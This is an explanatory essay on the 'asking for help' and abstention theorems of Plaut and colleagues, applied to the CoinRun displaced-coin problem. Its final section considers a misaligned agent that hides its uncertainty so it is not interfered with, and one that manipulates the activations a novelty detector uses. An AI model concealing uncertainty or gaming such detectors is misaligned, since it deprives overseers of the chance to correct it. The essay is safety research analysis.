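Asking for help in unfamiliar states provably works if the agent's measure of unfamiliarity reflects what it should do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can then come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreversible. The proof assumes that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. That assumption is harder to justify when a coin has been moved, because the new state may look similar but require a different action.

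Some such assumption is necessary, as Plaut and colleagues show with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't tell which is which before it chooses, and can't go back if it chooses wrongly. Most learning algorithms with guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for example because the agent returns to the start after each episode.

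Here the agent never returns to the start, never observes a reward, and learns only from the mentor's answers. Let m(s) be the action the mentor takes in state s. Over T steps, the agent visits states s_t and takes actions a_t, while a mentor starting from the same place would visit states s*_t. The agent's regret is the difference in expected reward:

Regret = E[ Σ_t r(s*_t, m(s*_t)) − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ]

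The mentor's total comes from its own run, so an agent that chooses the bad action at the first step has a regret of T − 1. Some other definitions of regret count only what the agent could still achieve from the states it reached, so they would assign it no regret after that step. Under the theorem, regret per step and requests per step both tend to zero as T grows. The mentor need not be optimal, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's.

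### Local generalization

Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action a in state s. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for all states s and s′,

|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

The first term on the left is the safety of the mentor's action in state s, and the second is the safety of taking in s the action the mentor took in s′. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying lowers safety by at most 2 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues note that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy would otherwise be easy to learn.

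### When the agent asks

The agent runs a default learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions, and keeps a store of states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. At each step:

1. The default algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the state with the answer.
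4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The default algorithm also requests the mentor's answer at random, with probability k/T at each step, and learns from those answers.

The agent can therefore ask for help in a state very similar to one it has already seen, if the mentor took a different action in the earlier state. Most novelty scores don't depend on the mentor's actions. The random requests resemble the baseline that established detectors failed to beat in CoinRun, but this agent learns from the answers.

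### Why both rates fall

The proof first bounds how often the default algorithm proposes something the mentor would not do. The algorithm learns from the mentor's answers at about k randomly chosen steps, and makes only a few mistakes on those steps if the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. Since those steps are a random sample, the algorithm makes about T/k times as many mistakes over all T steps.

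Local generalization then limits how much each mistake can reduce safety. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away, so the action reduces safety by at most Lε.

The number of requests is also limited. Apart from random requests, the agent asks for help only when the proposal is wrong, which is rare, or when it is right but no stored state with that action is within ε. Each request in the second case adds a state more than ε from every stored state with the same action, and only about (D/ε)ⁿ such states fit into an n-dimensional region of width D.

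Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Suppose there are two dimensions, two actions and a million steps, with L and D both equal to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, k is 100,000, the default algorithm makes 10 mistakes, and ε is 0.01. The total loss of safety is at most 0.1, and the agent asks on about 12% of steps. With a trillion steps, the limit on the loss falls to 0.01 and the asking rate to about 1%.

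To extend the safety guarantee to reward, the proof splits regret into two parts. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and action-based regret measures how much worse its actions are in the states it reached. The bound on lost safety also limits how far the agent's distribution over states can drift from the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, a drift of at most 0.1 lowers reward by at most 0.1 per step. Action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, so total regret grows more slowly than T.

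The bounds are weak in high dimensions. Under the same simplifications, it takes about 10^(2n+2) steps to get the random requests down to 10% of steps, or a million for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They also assume that the agent observes the full state, which a CoinRun agent does not, and that it computes distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector.

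### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or slow to respond. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking for help. At each step, the agent receives an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns the result only if it commits.

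The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Abstaining is always safe.
- Inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Committing earns a positive reward at one fully familiar point, the origin.
- The reward for committing changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and the agent knows L.

The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of steps, and abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes, commits inside each, and averages the rewards for each cube. It stops committing in a cube once even an optimistic estimate of the average is negative. A mistake inside the ball can lose only a limited amount, because the reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance. With a million steps and L = 1, the worst loss from one commitment is about 14.

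Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary but not always sufficient. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, an algorithm that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per step tends to zero, because a single commitment might lose about LT, while always abstaining might forgo T.

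Apart from steps outside the ball, the regret bound grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1). Ignoring constants, the bound per step stays above 1 until T reaches about 10²⁰, even in two dimensions. So the theorem shows that cautious learning is possible in principle, but it guarantees little over realistic periods.

Abstention relies on similarity as much as asking does. Suppose 99% of the inputs in a cube are ordinary frames where committing earns 1, and 1% are frames with a displaced coin, where committing earns −20. Committing earns 0.79 on average, so the agent never learns to abstain there and loses an average of 0.2 per step to the displaced-coin frames. The limit on how fast rewards can change excludes such a cube if it is small enough, but the limit must hold in the space where the agent measures distance.

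### A moved coin in pixel space

Consider a 64 by 64 image in which a coin covers 4 by 4 pixels. Moving the coin changes 16 pixels where it was and 16 where it is now, or 32 out of 4,096, which is about 0.8%. (These figures and the calculations below are illustrative.)

Suppose the coin moves from the ground to a ledge, so the mentor jumps instead of running, and suppose continuing to run would be fatal. We scale Euclidean distance so that a black image and a white image are 1 apart. If each of the 32 pixels changes completely, the two frames are √32/64, or about 0.09, apart. Copying "run" from the first frame to the second lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, so L must be at least 11.

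With a constant of 11, the inequality holds for this pair but is useless for most others. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the inequality doesn't constrain frames more than 0.09 apart, and frames that differ completely in 1,000 pixels are 0.49 apart. With a threshold well below 0.09, the agent would ask for help in almost every new level, but with a higher one, it could match the coin on the ledge to a stored frame in which the mentor ran, and run past the coin.

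Each frame can instead be described by how far the coin is ahead of the agent and above it, as fractions of the screen. If the ledge is half a screen high, the two frames are 0.5 apart, and L = 2 is enough for this pair. Frames from different levels with the coin in the same relative position are at distance 0, so new wallpaper triggers no requests. The description also has 2 dimensions instead of 4,096. A real level would need more numbers for enemies and gaps, but far fewer than one per pixel.

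Even this description can change too slowly where the right action changes abruptly. If the mentor runs until the last step from which a jump can reach the coin, two nearly identical positions require different actions, and confusing them is fatal. The assumption is easier to satisfy if the mentor jumps several steps earlier, because the agent can then copy "run" for one step too long without harm.

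Plaut discusses the same difficulty with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, local generalization might fail in an encoding with a single dimension for size. If leaving a 3.1 mm spot untreated, as the mentor would a 3 mm spot, reduced safety by 0.8, L would have to be at least 8 per millimeter. In Plaut's terms, a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. Adding a second dimension, 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones, would put them about 1 apart and reduce the required L to about 0.8.

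### Do standard detectors measure the right distance?

Plaut leaves open whether standard OOD detectors in effect compute similarity in a suitable space. Some, such as the Mahalanobis score, do compute a distance. Nearest-neighbor distance on the agent's activations is close to what the theorem's algorithm needs, except that it usually ignores which action the mentor took. Entropy and maximum probability aren't distances to earlier states, though they might correlate with one.

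Whether the space is suitable depends on what it leaves out. Activations shaped by a proxy goal may leave out the coin, so that a ledge with a coin and the same ledge without one are at distance 0. The inequality then requires that copying the mentor's action from one ledge to the other loses nothing. This is false if the mentor jumps only for the coin and running on is fatal, and no constant L, however large, can fix it. Pixels include the coin, so a constant can work, but it has to be large.

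Testing the space on ordinary levels wouldn't reveal the problem. Designers could estimate L by finding pairs of nearby frames in which the mentor acted differently and measuring how much confusing them hurts performance. But if the coin is always at the wall in these levels, the mentor never jumps for a coin halfway along, so the estimate could be reassuringly small and still be wrong in deployment.

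### Choosing a space without choosing a goal

Designers apparently have to know that the coin matters before they can build a space in which its position matters. The theorems don't remove this difficulty. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that a suitable encoding only has to exist, and the agent needn't know which one it is. They contrast this with Bayesian methods, which need a prior that includes the true model of the world and a way to compute with it. But the agent still needs the distance from each new state to the stored ones, so whoever supplies those distances has to know what makes states similar.

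Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing the full encoding. This is plausible when unfamiliar states look strange, but less convincing when the unfamiliar feature is relevant to the goal, such as a displaced coin.

However, the designers don't need to know the full goal, only which features might matter to it. A space that records the positions of both the coin and the wall relative to the agent works whether the mentor seeks the coin or the wall. The guarantee fails if the designers leave out a feature that matters. Listing more features makes an omission less likely, but each one adds a dimension, so the agent makes more requests for help.

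Plaut also notes that close calls are hard to represent under a limit on how fast rewards change. A car that misses another by inches is in nearly the same state as one that crashes, but only the crash is irreparable. An agent should learn from the near miss, so a model has to treat the two states as similar while still allowing them to have opposite outcomes. Plaut lists how to do this as another open question.

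### Agents that would not ask

To avoid interference, a misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty and not ask for help. Plaut accepts that it probably would, but he intends help-seeking as part of alignment training, which may continue during deployment, rather than as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after deployment. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which would give it an incentive to ask for help to learn more about that objective.

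He offers the theorem's algorithm as an example, but its agent asks because a fixed rule compares a distance with a threshold, not because it expects to benefit from the answer. The example shows that designers can require an agent to ask, but not that an agent free to choose would do so. Even a rule the agent can't control protects against deliberate silence only if the agent can't influence the distances, for instance by changing the activations from which a detector computes them.

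In CoinRun, an agent can fail to ask for help even if it is hiding nothing. An agent that was uncertain about its objective would have a reason to ask at the ledge, but the training levels don't reward it for staying uncertain, so its designers would have to build that uncertainty in.
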